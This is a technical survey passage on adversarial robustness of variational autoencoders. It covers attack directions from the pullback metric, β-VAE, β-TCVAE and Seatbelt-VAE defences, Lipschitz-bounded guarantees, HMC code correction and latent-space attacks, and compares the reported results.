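Camuto and colleagues tested the role of noise by adding a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviations during training on MNIST. The margin grew as the constant increased. They didn't run the corresponding test on the Jacobian, because penalising its norm made the VAE a worse generative model.

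Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, found that the noise mattered much less when they limited how sharply the encoder's and decoder's outputs could change with their inputs anywhere. Changing the standard deviations then had little effect on the margin compared with changing this limit.

The two results are consistent if noise helps mainly by making the decoder flatter during training. This effect can be hard to see in the bound, because p also depends on σ. Suppose the decoder's multiplier is fixed at 1 and r = 1, while the encoder still multiplies by 5. When σ rises from 0.1 to 1, p falls from almost 1 to 0.68, and the bound falls from about 0.20 to 0.10. In this case, more noise weakens the guarantee because the decoder hasn't adapted to it.

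### The most damaging direction

Camuto and colleagues' bound summarizes the encoder's sensitivity in one number, but an attacker also needs to know which pixels to change. Khan and Storkey address this with the pullback metric, which measures the distance between two very similar images by the distance between their codes. Two changes to an image can be the same size in pixels, but the one that the encoder amplifies more will be larger under this metric.

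For a small perturbation η, the squared distance is

ηᵀGη, where G = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

Here J_μ is the Jacobian of the encoder's means and J_σ is the Jacobian of its standard deviations. The formula averages over the noise, using the same noise for the clean and perturbed codes. Kuzina and colleagues' 2021 attack used only the means, so it left out the second term.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the standard deviation is constant, and the mean code is

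4 × first pixel − 3 × second pixel

If the L2 norm of the perturbation is limited to 0.2, the attacker's best choice is to brighten the first pixel by 0.16 and darken the second by 0.12. This moves the code by 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Brightening the first by 0.12 and the second by 0.16 is a perturbation of the same size, but it moves the code by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

These two directions are the eigenvectors of G, the directions in which multiplying by G only rescales a perturbation. The scaling factors, called eigenvalues, are 25 and 0 in this example, and each is the squared amplification in its direction. Any perturbation can be split into parts along the eigenvectors, and the squared movement of the code is

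eigenvalue 1 × (part 1)² + eigenvalue 2 × (part 2)² + …

The squared parts add up to the squared size of the perturbation, which is fixed, so the attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation into the direction with the largest eigenvalue. Khan and Storkey prove the same result with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for finding a maximum under a constraint.

This direction is optimal only for moving the code, and only while the perturbation is small enough for G to describe the encoder. G also depends on how fast the posterior's standard deviation changes, but not on its size. If an encoder has a multiplier of 5, the corresponding eigenvalue of G is 25 whether σ is 0.1 or 1, although the decoder may respond very differently.

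### Testing the pullback metric

Khan and Storkey attacked standard VAEs trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CelebA by taking a single step along the leading eigenvector. In their examples, the inputs looked almost unchanged but the reconstructions were clearly different, and a larger step made the reconstructions worse. The attack needs no target image and no repeated search, unlike latent attacks that take many small steps.

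They then trained β-VAEs with 50 values of β from 0.01 to 10 on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. They scored each model by its spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of G. As β increased, the spectral radius fell, and the reconstructions became significantly worse only after larger steps.

Two details make the second result harder to interpret. Khan and Storkey multiply the step by the eigenvalue in their attack formula. If they did so in this experiment, the same nominal step would have changed the input more for models with larger eigenvalues, which would exaggerate the benefit of a high β. They also measured the error between the reconstruction and the original image, so the error includes the blur that a high β causes even without an attack.

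Their other score, von Neumann entropy, is meant to show whether G favours some directions over others:

−Σ eigenvalue × log(eigenvalue)

They interpret a low score as a sign that the directions are more equal. But if the eigenvalues add up to 1, a low score means the directions are less equal. For example, two eigenvalues of 0.5 give 0.69, while 1 and 0 give 0. They don't specify this normalisation, and without it the score depends on both the size of the eigenvalues and how equal they are. The spectral radius is therefore better evidence.

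Like the L2 distance between codes, the spectral radius depends on the arbitrary scale of the code, and it quadruples if every code doubles. Khan and Storkey's supplement avoids this by measuring changes in the code through the decoder:

G = J_μᵀ G_z J_μ + J_σᵀ G_z J_σ

G_z is the decoder's pullback metric, which measures how much a small change in the code changes the output. The scale of the code cancels out in this version. The spectral radius again fell as β increased.

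### Filling the gaps with mixup

Because a high β blurs the reconstructions, Khan and Storkey propose a different remedy based on mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples. They blend two images, using a random weight α, and blend their codes in the same proportion:

- mixed image = α × image 1 + (1 − α) × image 2
- mixed code = α × code 1 + (1 − α) × code 2

An added penalty trains the encoder to map a blend of two training images to the same blend of their codes, and the decoder to map that blended code back to the blended image. The decoder therefore has a target output for points between the codes of training images. For example, it should decode the point halfway between the codes of a 7 and a 0 as both digits, faintly overlaid.

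Mixup reduced the spectral radius on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and the example reconstructions still looked good. Khan and Storkey acknowledge that mixup isn't guaranteed to fill every gap, since the result depends on the amount of training data and the weight on the penalty. They also tested only steps along eigenvectors. A multi-step attack could adjust as the encoder's most sensitive direction changes, so the results don't establish how well mixup protects against one.

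### What β does to the decoder

*On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) helps explain why β affects robustness, although it doesn't study attacks. Kumar and Poole approximated the effect of the encoder's noise and found that β-VAE training implicitly penalizes steep decoders.

Suppose the code and the output are each one number, the decoder's multiplier is a, and the model treats pixel errors as Gaussian with variance 1. Noise with standard deviation σ in the code adds a²σ² to the expected squared error. Training can reduce this error by making the decoder flatter or the noise smaller, but the KL term charges for smaller noise. The best variance for a given decoder is

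σ² = 1 / (1 + a²/β)

If the encoder always uses this variance, the noise and the part of the KL term that depends on it combine into one penalty on the decoder:

(β/2) × log(1 + a²/β)

| β | Best σ when a = 10 | Penalty when a = 10 | Penalty when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 12.0 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 34.7 | 0.50 |

Raising β therefore widens the posterior of a steep decoder and increases the penalty on its steepness, but hardly changes the penalty on a flatter decoder. With several dimensions, the decoder's pullback metric replaces a².

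Kumar and Poole's approximation works best when β is small, because the codes then stay close to their means. On 5,000 held-out MNIST images, it stayed close to the β-VAE objective over a wide range of β, but the gap grew as β increased. Kumar and Poole also trained models on CelebA, replacing the noise with a simplified version of the penalty, and the generated faces had similar FIDs to those from β-VAEs. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) generalises the analysis and finds that β affects the decoder's steepness in the same way as the variance the model assumes for pixel errors.

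Camuto and colleagues reach a compatible result by a different route. They show that the best possible posterior for a β-VAE is proportional to

p(z) × p(x|z)^(1/β)

As β grows, the image has less influence on the posterior, which approaches the prior. For a linear decoder with Gaussian errors, the posterior variance is the same as in Kumar and Poole's formula. As β approaches infinity, the code loses all information about the image, so a very high β makes the model useless rather than robust.

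The effect on the encoder is less certain. Kumar and Poole's objective also penalises the squared size of the mean code. Camuto and colleagues rewrite this term as ‖Jx‖², where J is the encoder's Jacobian, and conclude that a higher β should make the encoder flatter. But ‖Jx‖² only measures how the code responds to scaling the whole image. In the two-pixel example, an image with pixel values 0.6 and 0.8 has a mean code of 0, so this term adds no penalty, although the encoder can still amplify a perturbation by a factor of 5.

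Their MNIST measurements do support the conclusion, since the norm of the encoder's Jacobian fell as β increased. The appendix describes the norm as rising on all three datasets. This is probably a mistake, because the appendix presents the rise as support for a theory that predicts a fall.

Under each theory, noise and steepness are linked, and a moderately higher β should make a VAE harder to attack, though not necessarily resistant to every attack. Kuzina and colleagues successfully attacked β-VAEs with a high β, even though the codes moved less.

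### Large perturbations and deep hierarchies

A Jacobian describes the encoder at one image and can be misleading even a short distance away. Suppose an encoder's output stays at 0 until a pixel has increased by 0.01, then rises 100 times as fast as the pixel. At the original image, the Jacobian is 0, the pullback metric indicates no sensitivity, and the leading term of Camuto and colleagues' bound is infinite. Yet increasing the pixel by 0.02 moves the code by 1. Barrett and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their bounds on the networks' maximum steepness across all inputs.

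Ramanaik and colleagues point out that most work on robustness has tried to limit the directions a network amplifies most and has paid less attention to those it shrinks almost to zero. Compression makes some shrinking unavoidable, and training can add to it by making the network's response more uneven across directions. The shrunken directions can make an attack stall, even though they look harmless in the Jacobian.

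The local measures also don't show where the code will end up. Changing the input along the leading eigenvector moves the code as far as possible, but a targeted attacker may need a less sensitive direction to reach the target image. Khan and Storkey studied only untargeted attacks with a limit on the L2 norm, and left targeted attacks and other norms to future work.

Camuto and colleagues' bound and Khan and Storkey's experiments cover VAEs with a single level of codes. In a deep hierarchy, a change at one level can affect the others, and some levels influence the output more than others. Willetts and colleagues found that a penalty on total correlation, which measures dependence between code dimensions, didn't bring the same robustness to a hierarchy arranged as a simple chain. They suggest this is because the decoder in such a chain receives only the lowest level, so an attacker needs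 to control only that level. In Kuzina and colleagues' attacks on NVAE, by contrast, matching the top levels worked best.

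## Can a variational autoencoder be made robust, and what does it cost?

Most defences change the VAE's training to try to avoid the steep networks and narrow posteriors that let a perturbation grow. Others leave a trained VAE as it is and correct the codes it produces. Both approaches have drawbacks, usually blurrier reconstructions, less accurate classification of the codes or slower processing.

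### More weight on the KL term

The simplest defence is the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the training objective by β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

A β-VAE with β = 1 is a standard VAE. A higher β widens the posteriors and makes the decoder's output less sensitive to changes in the latent code, but the code then carries less information about the image.

The loss of quality can be large. Kuzina and colleagues trained β-VAEs with β at 2, 5 and 10 and kept the most robust one for each test. Without any attack, its mean squared reconstruction error was 42% higher than a standard VAE's on MNIST (824 versus 579) and 25% higher on Fashion MNIST.

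The posteriors also widen only up to a point, because the KL term is smallest when their standard deviation is 1. In a β-VAE that Willetts and colleagues trained on CelebA with β = 10, the posteriors had stopped widening.

### A penalty on dependence between code dimensions

The β-TCVAE is more selective. Averaged over the training images, the KL term splits into three parts:

- the information that the code carries about the image
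- the total correlation, which measures dependence between the code's dimensions
- the KL divergence of each separate dimension from the prior

The β-VAE penalises all three more heavily, including the information needed for a sharp reconstruction. The β-TCVAE increases the penalty only on the total correlation:

average ELBO − (β − 1) · KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × …)

Here q(z) is the aggregate posterior.

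Suppose a code has two dimensions, and half of the images have codes near (−1, −1) and the other half near (1, 1). Each dimension takes the values −1 and 1 equally often. If the dimensions were independent, a quarter of the codes would be near each of the four corners, but the corners (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are empty. The total correlation is log 2, or about 0.69, and training can reduce it to zero by spreading the codes over all four corners. That removes two of the gaps an attacker could use. The gap around (0, 0) remains, because neither dimension ever takes a value near 0. Willetts and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty smooths out only gaps that don't line up with the axes of the latent space.

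The penalty is also awkward to calculate because the aggregate posterior depends on the whole training set and has to be estimated from a batch of images during training. With small batches, the β-TCVAE behaves much like a β-VAE. Willetts and colleagues used batches of 1,024.

They ran latent attacks on β-TCVAEs trained on simple shapes, chairs and 3D faces. The attacker's final loss rose clearly as β increased from 1, though in many cases it fell again at the highest values. In an attack on models trained on CelebA, the attacker tried to turn a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman into the magazine editor Anna Wintour. The standard VAE's output looked substantially like Wintour. The β-TCVAE's output didn't, but it wasn't a good picture of Jackman either.

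This blur doesn't account for all the robustness to latent attacks, because Willetts and colleagues found that as β increased, the distance between the attacked output and the target grew faster than the model's ordinary reconstruction error. The difference was much less clear for output attacks.

### The Seatbelt-VAE

To recover the lost detail, Willetts and colleagues applied the same penalty to a VAE with several levels of codes. In their Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder receives every level directly, not just the lowest one as in a simple chain. Training maximises

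average hierarchical ELBO − (β − 1) · total correlation of the top level

With a single level, this is the β-TCVAE again.

The tests were fairly demanding. The latent attacks tried to match the target's code on all levels at once, which worked slightly better than attacking only the top or bottom one. Each model faced 500 attacks of each of three kinds: a latent attack using the KL divergence, an output attack, and a latent attack using the 2-Wasserstein distance. For Gaussians with a separate variance per dimension, the square of that distance is

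‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖²

Narrow posteriors don't inflate it as they inflate the KL divergence, so it is a useful check on the KL results. Under all three attacks, models with the penalty did better than standard VAEs, and Seatbelt-VAEs did better than models with one level. In the Jackman example, the Seatbelt-VAE's output still looked like Jackman.

The clearest figures come from classifiers that used the VAE's codes or reconstructions. Each entry below gives the classifier's accuracy before and after an attack on the VAE.

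| Dataset and classifier input | VAE | β-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, codes | 57% → 16% | 49% → 26% | 48% → 39% |
| CIFAR-10, reconstructions (fully connected classifier) | 49% → 17% | 46% → 25% | 47% → 38% |
| CIFAR-10, reconstructions (convolutional classifier) | 44% → 7% | 42% → 32% | 41% → 34% |
| SVHN, codes | 72% → 15% | 69% → 46% | 78% → 57% |

On CIFAR-10 codes, the attack reduced accuracy from 57% to 16% for the standard VAE and from 48% to 39% for the Seatbelt-VAE. The Seatbelt-VAE therefore has the higher average accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 28% of the images. A user who mainly fears a few serious mistakes might still prefer it when attacks are rarer. On SVHN codes, the Seatbelt-VAE was more accurate both with and without the attack.

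These attacks used a single penalty on perturbation size, C = 1, so the changes weren't necessarily equally large for each model.

The Seatbelt-VAE also kept more detail than the β-TCVAE as β increased. With four levels and β = 20, its reconstructions of CelebA faces preserved people's identities better. Its ELBO, calculated without the extra penalty, also fell more slowly.

A regularised VAE has no separate defensive component for an attacker to get around, so an attack that uses the trained model's gradients already accounts for the defence. Willetts and colleagues tested only targeted attacks. Their main omission is untargeted attacks, which have an easier goal.

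### Is disentanglement responsible?

Researchers originally developed the β-VAE and β-TCVAE for disentanglement, making each dimension of the code correspond to one recognisable property, such as the rotation of a face. Willetts and colleagues attribute the robustness of these models to the smoother, noisier codes that the penalty produces, and explicitly don't claim that disentanglement itself makes codes harder to attack. They compared the attacker's loss with a standard disentanglement score for β-TCVAEs with β between 1 and 10 and found no simple relationship.

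Disentanglement is also logically separate from robustness, because a code can lose its disentanglement without making attacks on the reconstruction any more or less damaging. Suppose a code has one dimension for rotation and one for size, and we turn the code space by 45 degrees and make the decoder turn it back. Each dimension is now a mixture of rotation and size, but every input still gives the same reconstruction, so an attack on the reconstruction does the same damage as before.

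The opposite claim, that disentanglement "enhances robustness against adversarial attacks", still appears in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025), which cites an earlier paper for it. The 2025 paper is about interpretability. Its model, Aux-VAE, ties chosen code dimensions to known physical quantities, such as the radius of a galaxy in a simulated telescope image. Given all five quantities behind the images, Aux-VAE scored 0.88 on the paper's disentanglement measure, compared with 0.48 for a β-VAE.

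Ganguli and colleagues don't evaluate the model's resistance to attack. Their closest experiment adds random noise to groups of code dimensions to see which ones matter for the reconstruction. When the labelled dimensions covered all five quantities, adding noise to them damaged the reconstructions, while adding noise to the others had no visible effect. This shows where the code holds the information, but not how easily an attacker could change the code by altering the image. Running the same attack on Aux-VAE and the β-VAE would test the claim directly.

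### An independent test of the regularised models

Kuzina and colleagues retested the β-VAE and β-TCVAE with untargeted attacks, which used 50 gradient steps to push the code as far as possible from its original value. They attacked 50 images from ten starting points each, then compared the clean and attacked reconstructions using MS-SSIM, where higher scores mean less damage.

| Dataset and largest pixel change | VAE | β-VAE | β-TCVAE |
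|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| ColorMNIST (digits in seven colours), 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| ColorMNIST, 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The β-VAE was more robust than the standard VAE on both sets of digits but less robust on clothing. The β-TCVAE gave no consistent improvement, even though Kuzina and colleagues chose the value of β that looked most robust on the measure they were reporting, which should bias the results in its favour.

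The retest suggests that the penalty's benefit in a one-level VAE depends on the data and the attack. It doesn't refute the earlier experiments, which used different datasets, targeted attacks and many more values of β. It also didn't include the Seatbelt-VAE, so the evidence for the strongest of these results still comes only from that model's designers.

### Training for consistent codes

A defender can also train the encoder on attacked images, rather than rely on wider posteriors to make it less sensitive. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues proposed this in 2020 and called the method smooth encoders. According to Kuzina and colleagues' survey of attacks, training searches for the small pixel change that moves an image's posterior furthest, measured by the Wasserstein distance. The encoder can then learn to give the clean and altered images similar codes.

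The same group's companion method, the autoencoding VAE (AVAE), starts from a different inconsistency. If a VAE encodes an image of a 7, decodes it and encodes the result again, the second code may differ from the first. According to Barrett and colleagues, Cemgil and colleagues link a VAE's adversarial vulnerability with this kind of mismatch, in which reconstructing a reconstruction changes it.

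The reported accuracies are far higher than those of the other defences. In the comparison that Kuzina and colleagues compiled, an attacker tried to fool a classifier that read digits from ColorMNIST codes:

| Model | No attack | Largest pixel change 0.1 | Largest pixel change 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| β-VAE | 88% | 8% | 5% |
| Smooth encoder, 0.1 version | 94% | 89% | 2% |
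| Smooth encoder, 0.2 version | 95% | 92% | 87% |
| AVAE | 97% | 88% | 55% |

The 0.1 version of the smooth encoder failed almost completely when the pixel changes doubled, while the AVAE declined more gradually. We would expect the smooth encoder's failure, because it was trained on perturbations up to a certain size. It means the defender has to guess the attacker's limit in advance.

It is uncertain how much these methods worsen the VAE's output. In the same comparison, they have mean squared errors of about 1,372 and FIDs of roughly 12 to 16, compared with 261 and 2.1 for the standard VAE. Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the published figures and contacted Cemgil and colleagues. The errors do look odd, because they range only from 1,372 to 1,379 across six versions of the two methods, while robustness and FID vary much more. It seems more likely that the error was calculated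 differently than that all six models are equally bad at reconstruction.

The accuracies come from the original publication, which used projected gradient descent for its attacks. Kuzina and colleagues trained the standard VAE and the β-VAE themselves, possibly with a different architecture and test procedure. The results are strong evidence that training on attacked images protects a classifier against similar attacks, but weaker evidence about reconstructions, which this test didn't measure.

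### A guarantee from limited steepness

To avoid depending on the choice of attack, Barrett and colleagues build VAEs with a robustness guarantee for every perturbation up to a certain L2 norm. They do this by limiting each network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can multiply the distance between any two inputs.

If a network has several layers, its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. To get a three-layer network with a constant of 8, for example, it is enough to give each layer a constant of 2. Barrett and colleagues do this in three steps:

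1. Adjust each layer's weight matrix until it preserves lengths as far as its shape allows, so that on its own it can't increase a distance.
2. Multiply the layer's output by the chosen factor, here 2.
3. Apply GroupSort, an activation function that sorts the values within small groups, so it can't increase a distance either.

The usual activation function, ReLU, would also satisfy the limit, but it weakens gradients and restricts what the network can learn.

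Suppose the encoder's mean and the decoder each have a Lipschitz constant of 5. A perturbation can then grow by a factor of at most 25. Without noise, any perturbation up to 8/25 = 0.32 would therefore move the reconstruction by at most r = 8.

Sampling noise uses up part of this allowance. For a decoder with constant a, an encoder with constant b and fixed standard deviations σ, the average squared distance between the clean and attacked codes is at most

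b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖²

where δ is the perturbation. The reconstruction can only move further than r if the codes are more than r/a apart. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that is at most the average squared distance divided by (r/a)². If the defender accepts a failure rate f, solving for the perturbation gives

guaranteed radius = √(f · (r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b

With f = 0.5, this is the r-robustness criterion from the earlier theory. Barrett and colleagues also derive another bound, which is tighter in some cases but not for the values below. For ten code dimensions, r = 8 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, settings that they used on MNIST, the formula gives these radii:

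| Lipschitz constant of encoder and decoder | Guaranteed L2 radius |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.05 |

The guarantee holds for every input, and the defender can calculate it before training, whereas the bound by Camuto and colleagues requires measurements of a trained model. Barrett and colleagues also prove a version for standard deviations that depend on the image, but this version gives a separate radius for each image.

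The guaranteed radii are small. A perturbation with a norm of 0.22, spread evenly over an MNIST image, changes each pixel by about 0.008, whereas the latent attacks by Kos and colleagues had an average norm of 2.96. The guarantee also permits considerable damage, since switching 64 pixels between black and white produces a distance of r = 8 and can remove a large part of a digit. When the Lipschitz constants are 5, halving r to 4 reduces the radius from 0.22 to 0.11.

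Barrett and colleagues estimated the true margins with repeated maximum damage attacks, and every estimate was larger than the corresponding guaranteed margin, often much larger. Their VAEs also had larger margins on average than standard VAEs for every Lipschitz constant tested.

Reconstructions became less accurate as the constants decreased, and below about 5 they were too inaccurate to be useful. Above about 10, the models were no more robust than standard VAEs.

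Limiting the decoder's steepness can also make generation worse, because codes must be further apart to produce different pictures. If two digits are 10 apart in pixel space, a decoder with a Lipschitz constant of 5 needs codes at least 2 apart, and one with a constant of 2 needs them at least 5 apart. In the models that Barrett and colleagues trained, the codes spread far beyond the prior, so a code drawn from the prior could fall where the decoder had learned nothing useful. Putting more weight on the KL term, as a β-VAE does, reduced the spread, but this weighting also removes detail from the pictures.

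The experiments used three-layer, fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, small enough to train on a laptop. The method extends to convolutional networks in principle, but these experiments don't show whether it would give a large face model a useful guarantee while keeping its pictures sharp.

### Correcting the code after an attack

Retraining isn't always possible, for instance when a company uses a VAE that someone else trained. Kuzina and colleagues therefore leave the model unchanged and correct each latent code before using it.

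Their method relies on a mismatch between the encoder and the decoder. Suppose an attacked image still looks like a 7, but the encoder gives it the code of a 0. The decoder turns that code into a 0, which matches the image poorly. A code that decodes to a 7 would match much better. In probabilistic terms, the attack has moved the code to a place where its probability is low under the exact posterior but high under the encoder's approximate posterior.

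The correction searches for a better code with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC methods draw samples from a distribution by making a long series of small random moves. HMC treats the code as a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is

U(z) = −log p(x′|z) − log p(z)

where x′ is the attacked image. Codes that explain the image well and are plausible under the prior lie in the valleys. The procedure is:

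1. Encode the attacked image and draw a starting code.
2. Give the code a random push.
3. Let it roll for several small steps, using the gradient of U to update its speed and direction.
4. Compare the total energy, height plus energy of motion, before and after. If it has fallen, accept the new code. If it has risen by an amount e, accept the new code with probability exp(−e) and otherwise return to the old one.
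5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then decode the result or pass it to the classifier.

If the energy rises by 0.5 in step 4, for example, the chance of accepting the move is about 61%. Uphill moves help the code leave a shallow valley, but it may not cross a high ridge between the region for 0s and the region for 7s in the time available.

Kuzina and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between the corrected codes of the attacked image and the encoder's codes for the clean one. They measure it by total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. The bound adds up three errors:

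- the error left because the chain stopped after a finite number of steps
- √(½ · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))), which measures how far the encoder's posterior is from the exact one on the clean image
- a term that shrinks to zero with the size of the perturbation

The theorem explains why the correction can work but guarantees little in practice. Total variation never exceeds 1, and the second error alone reaches 1 when the KL divergence is 2, at which point the bound is trivially true. The third term is also known to be small only for very small perturbations.

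### What the correction achieves

The table below compares a standard VAE with and without HMC. The attacks changed pixels by at most 0.1. Similarity is the MS-SSIM between the clean and attacked reconstructions, and the accuracies are for a linear classifier applied to the codes.

| Task | Similarity: VAE | Similarity: with HMC | Attacked accuracy: VAE | Attacked accuracy: with HMC | Clean accuracy: VAE | Clean accuracy: with HMC |
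|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 | 0.88 | 8% | 25% | 90% | 76% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0% | 14% | 78% | 56% |
| ColorMNIST, digit | 0.36 | 0.96 | 4% | 16% | 100% | 42% |
| ColorMNIST, colour | 0.36 | 0.96 | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |

The correction repaired reconstructions very well on ColorMNIST, well on MNIST and only slightly on clothing. For larger attacks on MNIST, where pixels could change by 0.2, it raised the similarity score between attacked and clean reconstructions from 0.36 to 0.76. Kuzina and colleagues also found improvements on existing NVAE models trained on MNIST and CelebA.

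The classification results are much weaker. Although the abstract says that performance on images without an attack doesn't decrease, accuracy on clean ColorMNIST digits fell from 100% to 42%. The claim does hold for reconstruction error, which fell from 579 to 478 on MNIST and from 814 to 764 on Fashion MNIST. Classification probably suffers because the classifier was trained on the encoder's mean codes, and HMC moves codes to regions where the decoder works well but the classifier had no training data. Training the classifier on corrected codes might help.

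HMC also requires more computation. Kuzina and colleagues tested up to 1,000 HMC steps and found that more steps gave better reconstructions but took longer. Each step contains several smaller moves, each of which needs a gradient through the decoder. With ten moves per step, 500 steps would take about 5,000 forward and backward passes through the decoder, while an ordinary reconstruction takes one forward pass. This may be fast enough for checking a suspicious photograph, but it is hardly practical for compressing video.

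### An attacker who knows about the correction

In their main tests, Kuzina and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the correction and might not have access to the decoder. But in the kitten scenario the attacker has a copy of the whole VAE, so the researchers also ran an adaptive attack that included HMC in the quantity the attacker optimised. Damaging the reconstructions was still much harder than without the correction.

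The correction should provide some real protection, because an altered image survives it only if, under the decoder, the wrong code explains that image better than the right one does. An image that still looks like a 7 usually won't meet that condition.

But the adaptive attack may also have failed because it was weak. Gradients are hard to follow through HMC because it takes many random steps, each of which is either accepted or rejected outright. Kuzina and colleagues note that more sophisticated adaptive attacks exist for classifiers, and leave their use on VAEs to future work. The GRILL experiments suggest that ordinary gradient attacks overstate the protection provided by a similar correction.

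### Robustness and reconstruction quality

Robustness on its own is easy to achieve. A decoder that ignores its code and always draws the same average digit is perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its output, but it is also useless. A robustness score therefore means little without the same model's reconstruction quality.

Training-time defences move a VAE partway towards this extreme. A β-VAE discards information about the image, and a low Lipschitz constant limits how much the decoder's output changes when the code changes slightly. These defences suppress differences that an attacker would exploit, but they also suppress details such as a thin stroke or the shape of a mouth. There is no way to know in advance which of these differences a perturbation will imitate.

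The trade-off between robustness and reconstruction quality depends on the method. The Seatbelt-VAE loses less detail than the β-TCVAE at the same β because its extra levels give it more ways to describe an image. HMC improves both robustness and reconstruction error because it uses the decoder to check the encoder's output, but it takes more computing time and lowers classification accuracy.

The defences can't be ranked because the papers test them with different datasets, perturbation limits and measures of success. An accuracy of 87% on coloured digits, for example, can't be compared with a guaranteed radius of 0.22. Of the methods described here, only the Lipschitz method provides a guarantee, and only the correction works without retraining the model. For a classifier that takes the codes as input, training on attacked images has the best reported results.

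| Defence | What it changes | Main evidence of robustness | Main cost | How hard researchers attacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | More weight on the whole KL term | Better than a VAE on digits, worse on clothing | 42% higher reconstruction error on MNIST | Targeted and untargeted attacks using the model's gradients |
| β-TCVAE | Penalty on dependence between code dimensions | 26% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 codes, compared with 16% for a VAE; no consistent gain in a retest | Blurrier images and large training batches | Three kinds of targeted attack, plus untargeted attacks in the retest |
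| Seatbelt-VAE | The same penalty on the top level of a hierarchy | 39% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 codes | 9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 codes and a more complex model | Three kinds of targeted attack, including attacks on all levels |
| Smooth encoders and AVAE | Training for consistent codes | Up to 87% accuracy on ColorMNIST digits at a pixel change of 0.2 | Unclear, because the published reconstruction errors are in doubt | Multi-step gradient attacks on a classifier |
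| Lipschitz limits | Maximum steepness of both networks | Guaranteed L2 radius of 0.05 to 0.22 on MNIST with r = 8 | Less accurate reconstructions and codes that spread beyond the prior | The guarantee covers all attacks within the radius; maximum damage attacks tested larger changes |
| HMC correction | The code, after encoding | MS-SSIM rises from 0.36 to 0.76 on MNIST at a pixel change of 0.2 | Hundreds of extra steps per image and lower clean accuracy in most classification tests | One adaptive attack by its designers, and GRILL against a similar correction |

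## What happens to generated samples and likelihood scores under attack?

Besides reconstructing images, a generative model can decode a code that someone else sent, generate new images from random numbers, or score how typical an input is of its training data. Attackers can target all of these uses, often without involving an encoder.

### Changing the code instead of the image

An attacker can reach the code when the encoder and decoder are in different places. In the kitten scenario, the sender transmits only the code, so anyone who can alter the transmission can alter what the receiver sees.

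Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, showed that one fixed change can work on almost any code. They trained a VAE on CelebA and searched for a short vector that would add a smile to a face when added to its code, or remove a smile when subtracted. The search minimised

classification loss for the opposite label + norm of the vector

A separate classifier then scored the decoded faces. Its confidence that the altered faces were smiling was 0.98, compared with 0.79 for reconstructions of people who really were smiling. Such unusually clear smiles could reveal the attack. The attacker computes the vector in advance and doesn't need a new search for each picture.

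Lu and Chen describe their 2023 work as the first study of robustness in the latent space, although *LatentPoison* is six years older. Their contribution is a search for the worst change to each individual code z:

- untargeted: maximise distance(decoder(z′), decoder(z))
- targeted: minimise distance(decoder(z′), x_target)

In both cases, z′ must stay within a distance ε of z. The attacks targeted a standard VAE and two variants that replace the KL term with another way of keeping the codes close to a Gaussian. MMD-VAE compares the codes with random samples from a Gaussian, and SWT-VAE uses the Shapiro–Wilk test for normality. The codes had 10 dimensions for MNIST, 30 for Fashion MNIST and 128 for CelebA.

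Reconstructions got worse on all three datasets as ε increased. When the target was a black image, the standard VAE's MNIST reconstructions were almost entirely black at ε = 1. A code drawn from a ten-dimensional standard Gaussian is typically about √10 ≈ 3.2 from the origin, so a change of 1 is substantial, though much smaller than replacing the code. Black is an easy target for MNIST because most of each picture is already black.

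The choice of model mattered only on MNIST. Lu and Chen summarised each attack with an SSIM-based area similar to the AUDDC, where a larger area means a more robust model. On MNIST, the area was 0.51 for SWT-VAE, 0.38 for the standard VAE and 0.31 for MMD-VAE. On the other two datasets, the models' areas were within 0.005 of one another. The advantage of deterministic autoencoders over VAEs also nearly vanished on CelebA.

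A stronger penalty on total correlation, which helped against some attacks on the input, made attacks on the code slightly more effective. As β rose from 1 to 50 in a β-TCVAE, the area fell from 0.084 to 0.074. Attacks on the code bypass the encoder, so making the encoder less sensitive can't help against them, but that doesn't explain why the area fell.

Lu and Chen also tried adversarial training, or training a model on attacked examples. After each ordinary training step, they attacked the current codes, with a limit of ε = 0.05, and updated the decoder to produce the original images from the attacked codes. The resulting model was more robust than the standard VAE to weak attacks but had worse SSIM scores under strong ones.

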